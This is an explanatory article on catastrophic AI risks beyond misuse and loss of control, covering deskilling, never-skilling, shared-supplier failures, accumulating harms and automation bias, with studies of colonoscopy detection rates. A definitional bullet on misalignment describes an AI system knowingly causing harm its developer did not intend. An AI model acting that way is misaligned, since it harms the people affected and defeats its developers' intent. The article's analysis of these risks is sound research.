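# Catastrophic risks from AI other than misuse and loss of control: deskilling, dependence and supply failures

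## Which routes to AI catastrophe involve neither misuse nor loss of control?

Most research on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) deals with people using AI to do great harm, such as building a biological weapon, or with AI systems escaping human control. A smaller body of research covers catastrophes that would need neither. People could lose skills they still need because AI does the work for them. Hospitals, banks and power companies could come to depend on the same few AI systems and fail at the same time. Food supplies could break down, or AI could push governments into a war that none of them wanted. No one would be obviously to blame for such events, and researchers have had trouble agreeing on a name for them.

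A hospital shows the problem on a small scale. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional nurse, "Susan", through a night shift based on real nurses' experiences. An AI system sets the rota, and after a week of asking, Susan has found nobody on staff who can override it. Other tools summarise patients' charts and generate orders, which she checks for errors. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI. If a fault at a supplier switched these tools off, the nurses would have to draw up the rota, write the charts and work out the orders by hand, including some nurses who had never done so.

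The American patient-safety organisation ECRI calls a sudden, widespread loss of electronic systems "digital darkness". ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* lists cyberattacks, natural disasters, power failures, software errors and vendor outages among the possible causes. In every case, staff fall back on paper and on procedures they rarely use. Southwick (2026) reports in *How 'digital darkness' threatens patient safety* that after a cyberattack in November 2023, the American hospital group Ardent Health diverted ambulances for a few days and its staff went to office supply stores for more paper.

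The fault at the supplier is neither misuse nor loss of control. Nobody used AI to hurt a patient, and no AI system has escaped control. The tools have stopped working, and the staff want them back. The harm comes from the gap between what the tools did and what the people on the ward can do without them. A ransomware attack would involve a criminal, but the gap would be the same.

### Catastrophe, misuse and loss of control

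A global catastrophe is harm to human life or welfare on a worldwide scale, but researchers set very different thresholds for it. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković put 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage below the threshold, and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses above it. The Forecasting Research Institute, in a 2022 forecasting tournament, counted only events that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years, which today means more than 800 million people. A famine that killed 50 million people would therefore meet the first standard but not the second.

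An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of human influence from which there is no recovery. The tournament treated a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction. AI developers tend to be vaguer. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the safety plan of the AI developer Google DeepMind, set out to prevent "severe harm", by which they mean incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and give no number. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of tasks.)

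Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. Loss of control now usually means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This definition comes from the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single culprit or faulty system.

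"Systemic risk" has the least settled meaning of these terms. In finance it means the risk that interconnected failures will bring down a whole financial system. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy. The European Union's AI Act ties it to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act's recitals give weapons development and self-copying models as examples, so a systemic risk in European law can also be a case of misuse or loss of control. These usages share the idea of a risk that can spread through a whole society or economy, which is the plain sense of the term.

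### How the remaining category got its name

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda, defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine learning systems, for example when designers specify the wrong objective. By 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided risks into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both labels pick out only the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Their counterexample was the railways of 1914. On one prominent reading of the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and fully or not at all, which helped start and widen the war. Historians still dispute this, but if it is right, the railways did harm even though they worked as intended.

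Their "structural perspective" rests on a counterfactual test. If a change in one person's behaviour would have greatly reduced the chance of harm, it makes sense to look at that person's motives or competence. In many situations, such a change would have made little difference because somebody else would have done the same thing. They suggest that it can be more useful to ask why a slope became so steep than what set off the avalanche. The hospital can be seen in the same way, since replacing one manager would change little if every hospital faces the same pressure to buy labour-saving tools and stop paying for practice without them.

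Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe how AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. For example, better tracking of missiles and submarines could make a state fear for its ability to retaliate and tempt it to strike early in a crisis, perhaps without any AI weapon taking part. They also describe how existing pressures can shape AI. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. Commentators had first blamed the vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its rivals, and a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

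The third category caught on. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) already lists accident, misuse and structural risks as the standard set. Shah and colleagues split accidents in two and arrived at four areas:

- misuse, in which a user instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent;
- misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend;
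- mistakes, in which it causes harm without knowing, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line that needed maintenance;
- structural risks, which come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and which no change to one person's behaviour or one system's safety controls would have prevented.

They then left mistakes and structural risks out of their plan. Structural risks, they wrote, often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. They excluded mistakes on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, partly because "severe harm" is such a high bar. This is a serious argument against several of the routes considered here. But safety engineering's good record comes from a world where trained people could often take over from a failed machine, and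 fewer people could do so if those skills were lost.

Bengio and colleagues sort AI risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable systems and loss of control. The chapter on systemic risks covers the labour market and human autonomy, and its discussion of autonomy includes weaker critical thinking and excessive trust in AI. The hospital outage belongs to two of these groups, because the supplier's fault is a malfunction and the staff's dependence is a systemic risk. The systemic chapter is short partly because the review is designed to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

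Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) cover the widest range of risks in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They narrowed 1,781 academic documents to 86 and identified in them 13 categories and 50 sources of systemic risk. The categories are control (which covers loss of control), democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. None is named for the loss of human skills or the failure of essential services or the food supply, although "economy" or "irreversible change" could include parts of them. Uuk and colleagues recorded what academics had written about without judging how plausible it was, so the list does not show how likely any of the risks are.

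People concerned about AI catastrophe may be focusing on the wrong risks. *What we're missing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a parallel with *The Coal Question*, in which the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons worried that coal would run out. Because Jevons assumed society would not get past that problem, he did not ask what would happen if it kept burning coal, and so had no occasion to think about climate change. The parallel is a good reason to look beyond misuse and misalignment, but it is not evidence that there are other dangers to find.

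### Do the categories hold apart?

Several people who developed these schemes say their categories do not divide risks cleanly. Shah and colleagues state that their four areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. Clarke's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), written with Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. The Uber crash, for example, had structural causes but also involved some incompetence, and a language model that fills the internet with lies would involve both ill intent and an incentive to publish the model. In a later comment, Clarke called sorting risks this way mostly confusing, because harm often comes from a mixture of ill intent, incompetence and incentives.

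Krueger (2023) makes a different complaint in *Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), which is that "accident" suggests nobody could have seen the harm coming, and "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted it. Krueger thinks it more likely that somewhat selfish people will knowingly accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, and therefore holds that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. If Clarke is right that structure is a viewpoint, that last claim has no clear meaning, because every risk can be viewed that way.

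People who replied to Krueger defended the old terms. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the Google DeepMind plan, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can sound as if nobody was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, wanted a way to tell newcomers whether the people who switched on a deadly AI had meant it to kill. Much of this disagreement is about the connotations of "accident", but the part with practical consequences is about whether more careful developers would be enough, or whether competition would push them back towards carelessness.

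Past disasters partly support the second view. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes, and identifies structural mechanisms that preceded all three. Because it compares only cases that ended in disaster, it cannot show how often the same pressures do not lead to one. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) argues more generally that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and that AI and its surroundings keep changing each other through feedback loops. Kilian concedes that it is hard to tell which came first.

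The categories still help in choosing remedies, which is how Shah and colleagues meant them to be used. Restricting access to a model hinders a terrorist, and better training and monitoring may catch a misaligned system, but neither would help Susan's hospital, which needs a second supplier and staff who have practised working by hand. Clarke also usefully distinguishes AI risks with structural causes from "non-AI" risks that AI makes worse. In a nuclear war or a famine, the immediate cause of death may have nothing to do with AI, and a search for dangerous AI systems would miss it.

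### Skill, dependence and recovery

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, which can happen to people who rely on AI. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, gives the example of autopilots in the 1970s and 1980s, which turned pilots from operators into supervisors. At first, pilots missed warnings, trusted the autopilots too much and lost manual skill. Redesign and training later reduced these problems, so deskilling need not be permanent.

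Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill at all because AI did the work through which a person would have learned it, so the person has no earlier skill to refresh. The move from paper to electronic records is a parallel that predates current AI tools. Dr. Jayne, a columnist for the health-technology site HIStalk, expects that clinicians who have never seen the old paper charts will soon outnumber those who have, but suspects that the older group could still read them if they had to.

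Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool or another person, as when someone writes a shopping list. It is dangerous only when the tool could become unavailable and the task can't be delayed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It does harm even when the system is running normally, as when a nurse approves a wrong order.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several systems at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw. A backup that runs on the same model as the main system gives little protection against such a failure. Southwick reports that Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's president, asked hospital groups that keep all their data in one place what would happen if that place went down, and who else it would affect.

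Recovery capacity is the skills, supplies, equipment and institutions that a society uses to restore what it has lost. It varies widely, even between organisations of the same kind. According to Schabacker, Prisma Health in South Carolina recovered within hours when Hurricane Helene struck in 2024 because it had a plan. Ardent went without its electronic records for days. The American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser tells hospitals to plan for 30 days or more without their systems, the typical recovery time after a ransomware attack. *Unsafe at any AUC*, a 2026 paper on lessons from past disasters, distinguishes hazards, the conditions that can lead to a loss, from the losses themselves. By this definition, a hospital's inability to work without its AI tools is a hazard even while the tools are working.

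### From first failure to catastrophe

The proposed routes differ most in how directly the first failure would lead to mass death. The nuclear route is direct. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI could help a state find its opponent's warheads and submarines, or disable command systems, which would weaken the threat of retaliation that now deters attack. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how a first strike could then lead to nuclear winter, widespread famine and possibly extinction.

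Loss of skill is a much less direct route to catastrophe, because several other things would have to go wrong after it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that no single large failure is necessary, since smaller harms could build up to an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists mass unemployment and enfeeblement among these accumulating risks. Enfeeblement is a general decline in people's ability to act and govern themselves without AI.

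| Proposed route | What fails first | What would have to follow for a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation of smaller harms | Several institutions weaken, none of them fatally | A shock makes them bring one another down faster than anyone can repair them |
| Deskilling | Experienced workers can no longer do a vital task unaided | AI fails in many countries for longer than people can wait for retraining |
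| Never-skilling | Newcomers do not learn the task | The last people who know it retire, then AI fails and nobody can teach it |
| Knowledge collapse (a society's shared general knowledge falls to zero in an economic model) | People stop adding to what everyone knows | Society loses knowledge it needs to survive and cannot rebuild it from records |
| Common-cause failure of essential services | An AI model or supplier that many services share | Power, water, health care and payments stay down together, and manual operation fails too |
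| Food supply failure | Systems that plan, order or transport food | Shortages spread across continents and outlast stocks, trade and aid |
| Unintended war | Confidence that nuclear forces would survive a first strike | A crisis leads to a nuclear exchange, then to famine |
| Economic or political breakdown | Employment, public revenue or trust in institutions | Governments cannot restore order, and the collapse crosses borders |
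| Irreversible dependence, including gradual disempowerment (a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation) | People's ability to run institutions without AI | Nobody keeps enough skill or power to reverse the change |

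## How could separate, smaller harms add up to a catastrophe?

Most of the routes in the table start with a harm that a society can survive, such as an outage, a lost skill or a shortage. To cause a catastrophe, that harm would have to grow, or leave society too weak to cope with the next shock. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes in general terms how this could happen. Under its accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The paper contrasts this with "decisive" scenarios, in which a superintelligent AI system (one that far outperforms people) destroys or overpowers humanity in one abrupt event.

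Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total is dangerous. Emissions add up because every tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the atmosphere. Unemployment, surveillance and lost skills have no common unit, so they can only build up if they make one another worse. The argument therefore depends on showing how they would.

### The accumulative hypothesis

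Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how this could happen. A disturbance, such as a bug in one AI model, spreads to other systems that rely on the model. It can grow as it spreads, because other AI systems build on the faulty output or because the effects feed back and worsen the original fault. Eventually the network may reach a threshold at which one more small disturbance changes how the whole network behaves, much as a glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters.

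The threshold explains how a modest shock could do so much damage. A country might cope easily with a power cut in one decade but collapse after a similar one in the next if its hospitals, markets and government were already in trouble. Each AI system disrupts its own cluster of institutions in the economy, politics or the armed forces, and the damage from different clusters then combines, so no single system has to reach everywhere. As the damage builds up, society gets worse at correcting itself, and each new disruption becomes more likely to add to the existing ones.

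Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this world, AI-made falsehoods have made reasoned public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through smart appliances, and small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and dictatorships surveil their citizens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs.

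Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, already unstable financial markets crash, and riots follow. After years of disinformation, people are too distrustful to work together to restore order. Previously minor faults in AI systems spread through health care and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

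The scenario has several weaknesses as an illustration of the hypothesis. Its trigger is a deliberate attack, which makes it partly a case of misuse, although an accidental fault in widely shared software could have the same effect. The trigger is also large. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario does not show that accumulated weakness can make a small shock fatal, which is the hypothesis's most distinctive claim. Kasirzadeh writes that irreversible collapse becomes a real possibility, but describes nothing that would stop the survivors from rebuilding. No simulation supports the scenario, and Kasirzadeh lists simulations as future work.

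One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread around the world quickly, but most of those economies and supply chains were working again within a few years, so it does little to show that the world could not recover.

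### Hazards, vulnerabilities and risk factors

Research on natural disasters has a clearer way of separating a shock from the weakness that makes it deadly. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object that work on existential risk concentrates on dramatic single events, such as a supervolcano or a misaligned AI. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

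The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. An earthquake is a risk only if buildings or institutions could fail in one that strong, and only if they stand in an earthquake zone. In Susan's hospital, the hazard is the fault at the supplier, the vulnerability is the staff's inability to work by hand, and the exposure is the number of wards that rely on that supplier. (This is a narrower sense of "hazard" than the one in *Unsafe at any AUC*.)

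Nobody has units for multiplying these three factors, so the formula is best read as a reminder that removing any one of them removes the risk. For example, a hospital cannot prevent every fault at its supplier, but it can train its staff. Liu and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth's surroundings uninhabitable, where no amount of training would help. At the other extreme, they cite historical studies indicating that even a small outside shock can destabilise a vulnerable society.

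Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and water. Some result from inaction, such as the lack of effective global institutions for managing a crisis. Others are by-products of things people do for different reasons, such as the world's reliance on a few staple crops. A few are deliberate. For example, a nuclear power that plans to launch its missiles on warning of an attack accepts a higher risk of accidental war to deter its enemies. Dependence on AI would mostly be a by-product. A hospital might buy a charting tool to save its nurses time and later become unable to cope without it.

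A weakness of this kind can also make unrelated dangers worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI-driven unemployment, propaganda and cyberattacks could create enough distrust to undermine international cooperation, including on engineered pathogens and climate change. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for something that raises the danger from other causes without being a catastrophe itself.

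Ord took the idea from public health. Researchers can divide illness by cause, such as cancer or heart disease, but they can also ask how much illness of every kind would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord similarly asked how much existential risk would disappear without the prospect of war between great powers. Ord put the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and thought that removing the prospect of such a war might cut it by as much as a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points. Both figures are Ord's personal judgements, but they show how a factor could matter more than many of the dangers people usually list.

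Several of the routes in the table are easier to defend as risk factors than as catastrophes themselves. If doctors had lost the ability to diagnose patients without AI, a pandemic that coincided with a long outage would kill more people, though the virus would still be the immediate cause of death. A defender of this view has less to prove than Kasirzadeh, but still has to show how many more people would die, not just that some would. The extra deaths would result from both the pandemic and the loss of skill, so adding the totals for each would count them twice.

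### Four steps that each need evidence

Few researchers have traced these routes from beginning to end. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, criticizes the lack of concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could come to threaten humanity, and sets out to model six risks in this way: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The six do not include an accidental failure of essential services or a failure of the food supply. Chin adds that researchers often neglect second-order effects, such as the political instability that might follow mass unemployment.

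Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) propose in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that any account of smaller harms adding up to a catastrophe should separately explain the initial failure, how it spreads, why the barriers meant to contain it fail, and why there is no longer a realistic way to recover. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the next.

The initial failure is the easiest part to establish. Ardent Health went days without electronic records, which shows that a hospital group can lose systems it relies on. Showing that a failure would spread requires evidence of how services are actually connected. Researchers have shown mathematically that two networks that depend on each other can be more fragile than either would be alone. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such a model shows nothing about a real power grid until somebody has checked what the grid depends on and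 what protects it.

To show that the response would fail, an analyst has to explain why spare equipment, other suppliers, emergency services and manual procedures would all fall short. They could fall short even if most of them survived, because a society may be unable to get its engineers, machines and knowledge to the right place when communications are down or nobody knows who is in charge.

The claim that recovery would fail has the least evidence behind it. Recovery could still come after a long disruption or a missed date, so neither would show that the collapse was permanent. Past disasters have killed enormous numbers of people without ending humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki do not treat this record as a guarantee, but because of it, anyone who predicts a permanent collapse must explain what would be different next time.

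They give no probabilities. The numbers in the following example are invented and only show how the steps combine. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Illustrative chance | Chance if dependence on AI triples the last two |
|---|---|---|
| An AI-related failure disables an essential service in one country | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The failure spreads to much of the world | 0.1 | 0.1 |
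| The response fails, and tens of millions of people die | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| The survivors never recover | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| All four steps | 0.00025 | 0.00225 |

In the first column, the chance of the first three steps, which lead to a global catastrophe, is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. The chance of all four, which lead to an existential catastrophe, is 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. On these numbers, a global catastrophe is 20 times as likely as an existential one. People who disagree about the risk may be thinking of different outcomes.

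Sienicki and Sienicki express the same division as a general rule:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given the catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without the catastrophe)

Here the first part is 0.005 × 0.05. The second part covers a permanent loss of human influence without a disaster, as in the gradual disempowerment that Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe. The four-step chain omits such outcomes. The rule also helps in judging remedies. A measure that prevents only the milder catastrophes will make the remaining ones look harder to recover from, even though the total risk has fallen.

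In the second column, dependence on AI triples the chance of each of the last two steps, so the total rises ninefold to 0.00225, or about 1 in 440. For example, suppose power companies in many countries let the same AI system balance their grids. When it fails, engineers have to run the grids by hand for the first time in years, and their diagnostic tools may depend on the failed system. If the outage lasts, few people will be left who can train others. Dependence on the AI system has then weakened both the response and the recovery, and it may also have helped the failure spread, since a fault in shared software can affect every grid at once.

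Someone who estimated each step separately, with an ordinary power cut in mind, would miss this. Counting safeguards does not solve the problem either if a single cause could disable them all. Even a full legal right to switch off a faulty system may be of little use to an organisation that has no other way to keep its service running.

AI could also lower the risk. It can help operators detect faults early and respond to them, and a society that uses it might still keep its manual skills. If AI halved the chances of the last two steps instead of tripling them, the total probability would fall to 0.0000625, or 1 in 16,000. Whether AI raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the systems still work when people need them, and on what people can do if they don't.

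Long chains of this kind can make an outcome seem more or less likely than it is. A detailed story can seem too likely because each step sounds plausible, but ten steps with a chance of 0.8 each have a combined chance of only 0.11. A sceptic can make almost any outcome look negligible by splitting the route into many steps and giving each a chance well below 1, even when some would follow almost automatically from earlier ones. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. If each of the nine routes in the earlier table had a chance of 0.00025 and no two could happen together, the total would again be 0.00225.

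Errors also multiply. If each of the four original estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true answer could lie anywhere between about 0.000016 and 0.004, a 256-fold range. The product is too uncertain to use as a forecast. It is mainly useful for showing which step people disagree about, and for most of these routes that will be the response or the recovery.

### Would people let the harms build up?

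All of this arithmetic assumes that people carry on much as before while the danger grows. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks this is the central mistake in gradual scenarios, and takes those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues as the main examples. Jedlička argues that both scenarios contain only positive feedback, which amplifies harmful changes, as when a rumour of insolvency starts a run on a bank and the run makes the bank insolvent. On this reading, they lack negative feedback, which counteracts a change as a thermostat does, so society slides towards disaster with no meaningful opposition.

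Workers have resisted new technology before, which is a reason to expect opposition to AI. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have gone on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more opposition, partly because AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

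Governments will also respond in different ways. Jedlička suggests that the European Union may absorb job losses better than the United States because of its tradition of market regulation and social security, and that the Chinese Communist Party's power over the economy lets it control how AI spreads. If so, a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely. This matters for the four-step chain because countries that had adopted AI more slowly, or under stricter rules, might escape a failure that disabled the others and could then help them recover.

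Opposition might even come before the technology. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A widely believed prediction of catastrophe could then help prevent it.

The critique fits Kasirzadeh's scenario better than the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh does allow for negative feedback. A diagram of the accumulative path zigzags to represent local recoveries, and a footnote raises the question of how anyone could tell that a society was nearing the point where negative feedback can no longer contain the damage. In the scenario, though, resistance only makes matters worse. Riots deepen the crisis, and no protest wins a reform.

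Kasirzadeh wrote *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* before Jedlička raised this objection, so the paper doesn't answer it. The paper does address the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and requires monitoring to give early warning when a system becomes unstable. A defender could adapt this reply to Jedlička's point, since monitoring is a form of negative feedback, but monitoring would work only if somebody acted on the warnings.

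Sienicki and Sienicki likewise do not address Jedlička, but they answer a similar objection, that institutions will adapt to AI as they did to aviation and nuclear energy. They accept that these examples show institutions can improve, but not that the improvement will be sufficient, because institutions can get better and still fall behind a technology that changes faster. A defender of the accumulative hypothesis could say the same about protest and regulation. The Luddites are an awkward precedent for Jedlička because the looms spread despite their resistance.

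Jedlička concedes a good deal to this argument. Societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but Jedlička warns against survivorship bias, drawing lessons only from the cases that turned out well. Jedlička also accepts that the outcome of a conflict over AI is uncertain. A government might crush the opposition and entrench the existing order for decades, or there might be a revolution. Either could involve violence, so some of the conflict Jedlička wants to add to the scenarios could be the shock that triggers a collapse.

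Another reply, which does not appear in these sources, applies especially to deskilling and dependence. People protest against harms they can see, such as job losses, which a trade union can organise around. It is much harder to notice that a radiologist is losing the ability to read scans without AI, or that ten banks use the same supplier, and neither does any harm while the tools work. Negative feedback would probably be weakest for harms like these. Much of the pressure for reform would come only after the first large failure, and how much it helped would depend on how much skill and spare capacity were left.

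## Do skilled people lose their skills when they work with AI?

A loss of skill may stay hidden until somebody takes the AI away and checks. Researchers have done this with only a few groups of professionals. The two main studies followed doctors who look for growths in the bowel, and only one study found a decline. Researchers have studied airline pilots for longer, but with automation much older than today's AI. In both jobs, where researchers measured a loss, people got worse at some of their work but could still do it.

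### How automation removes practice

The classic explanation for skill loss comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Routine work used to keep the operator in practice. Without it, the operator is less prepared for the rare, hard cases that remain.

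Manual skill is the simplest example. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, with a few well-timed actions. A novice over-corrects, so the process swings above and below the target. Bainbridge pointed out that an expert who has spent a long time watching a machine may have become a novice again. Yet people usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

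Mental skills fade in a similar way. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, which takes time to build. Those at manually run plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency may have to act before forming it.

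Watching a machine do the work is a poor substitute for doing it. Even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls may also compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until it can no longer be controlled.

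Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. The paper's final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

AI can improve results while greatly reducing how much practice people get. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut radiologists' scan-reading work by 44%. The trial did not test whether the radiologists became worse at reading scans without AI.

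### Automation bias

Many people who work with AI check its suggestions instead of doing the task themselves. If they accept those suggestions without much thought, they miss the AI's mistakes and lose practice in making their own judgements. Automation bias could therefore speed up the process that Bainbridge described.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on this kind of checking with 2,784 people from an online work platform. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.

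Participants who had to supply a correction rejected fewer figures and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but this gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences between participants. The experiment therefore shows that requiring a little extra effort can make people more likely to agree with AI, but not that it makes their work worse overall. A cash bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference.

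The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they couldn't spot without understanding the rules for counting emissions. If professionals behave the same way, a loss of expertise would do most harm where the AI's mistakes look plausible. Participants who were more sceptical of AI also caught more errors, but the researchers measured scepticism rather than assigning it, so something else about the sceptics could explain the difference.

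Every participant in the experiment saw suggestions, so it cannot show how many mistakes people would have made without them. Online workers checking unfamiliar tables may also care less about the result than professionals do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. However, Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from an AI model misled even doctors who had trained in how to use AI.

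### Two studies of colonoscopy

Automation bias affects people while they use AI, but to measure deskilling, researchers have to see how people work without it. Colonoscopy is well suited to this. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools mark suspicious spots on the live video. Doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

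*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unassisted procedures from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors got used to the tool.

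Unassisted detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and that he suspected over-reliance on AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such fall in Norway. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. In Norway, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Six of the doctors were experienced, which here meant more than 1,000 earlier procedures. Their detection rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after. (The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool and showed no clear loss afterwards.)

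| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors only |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unassisted procedures, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,075 and 1,045 |
| Timing of the later unassisted procedures | On days without AI, while the doctors used it on other days | After the researchers had removed AI altogether |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's own estimate |
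| Detection rate, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

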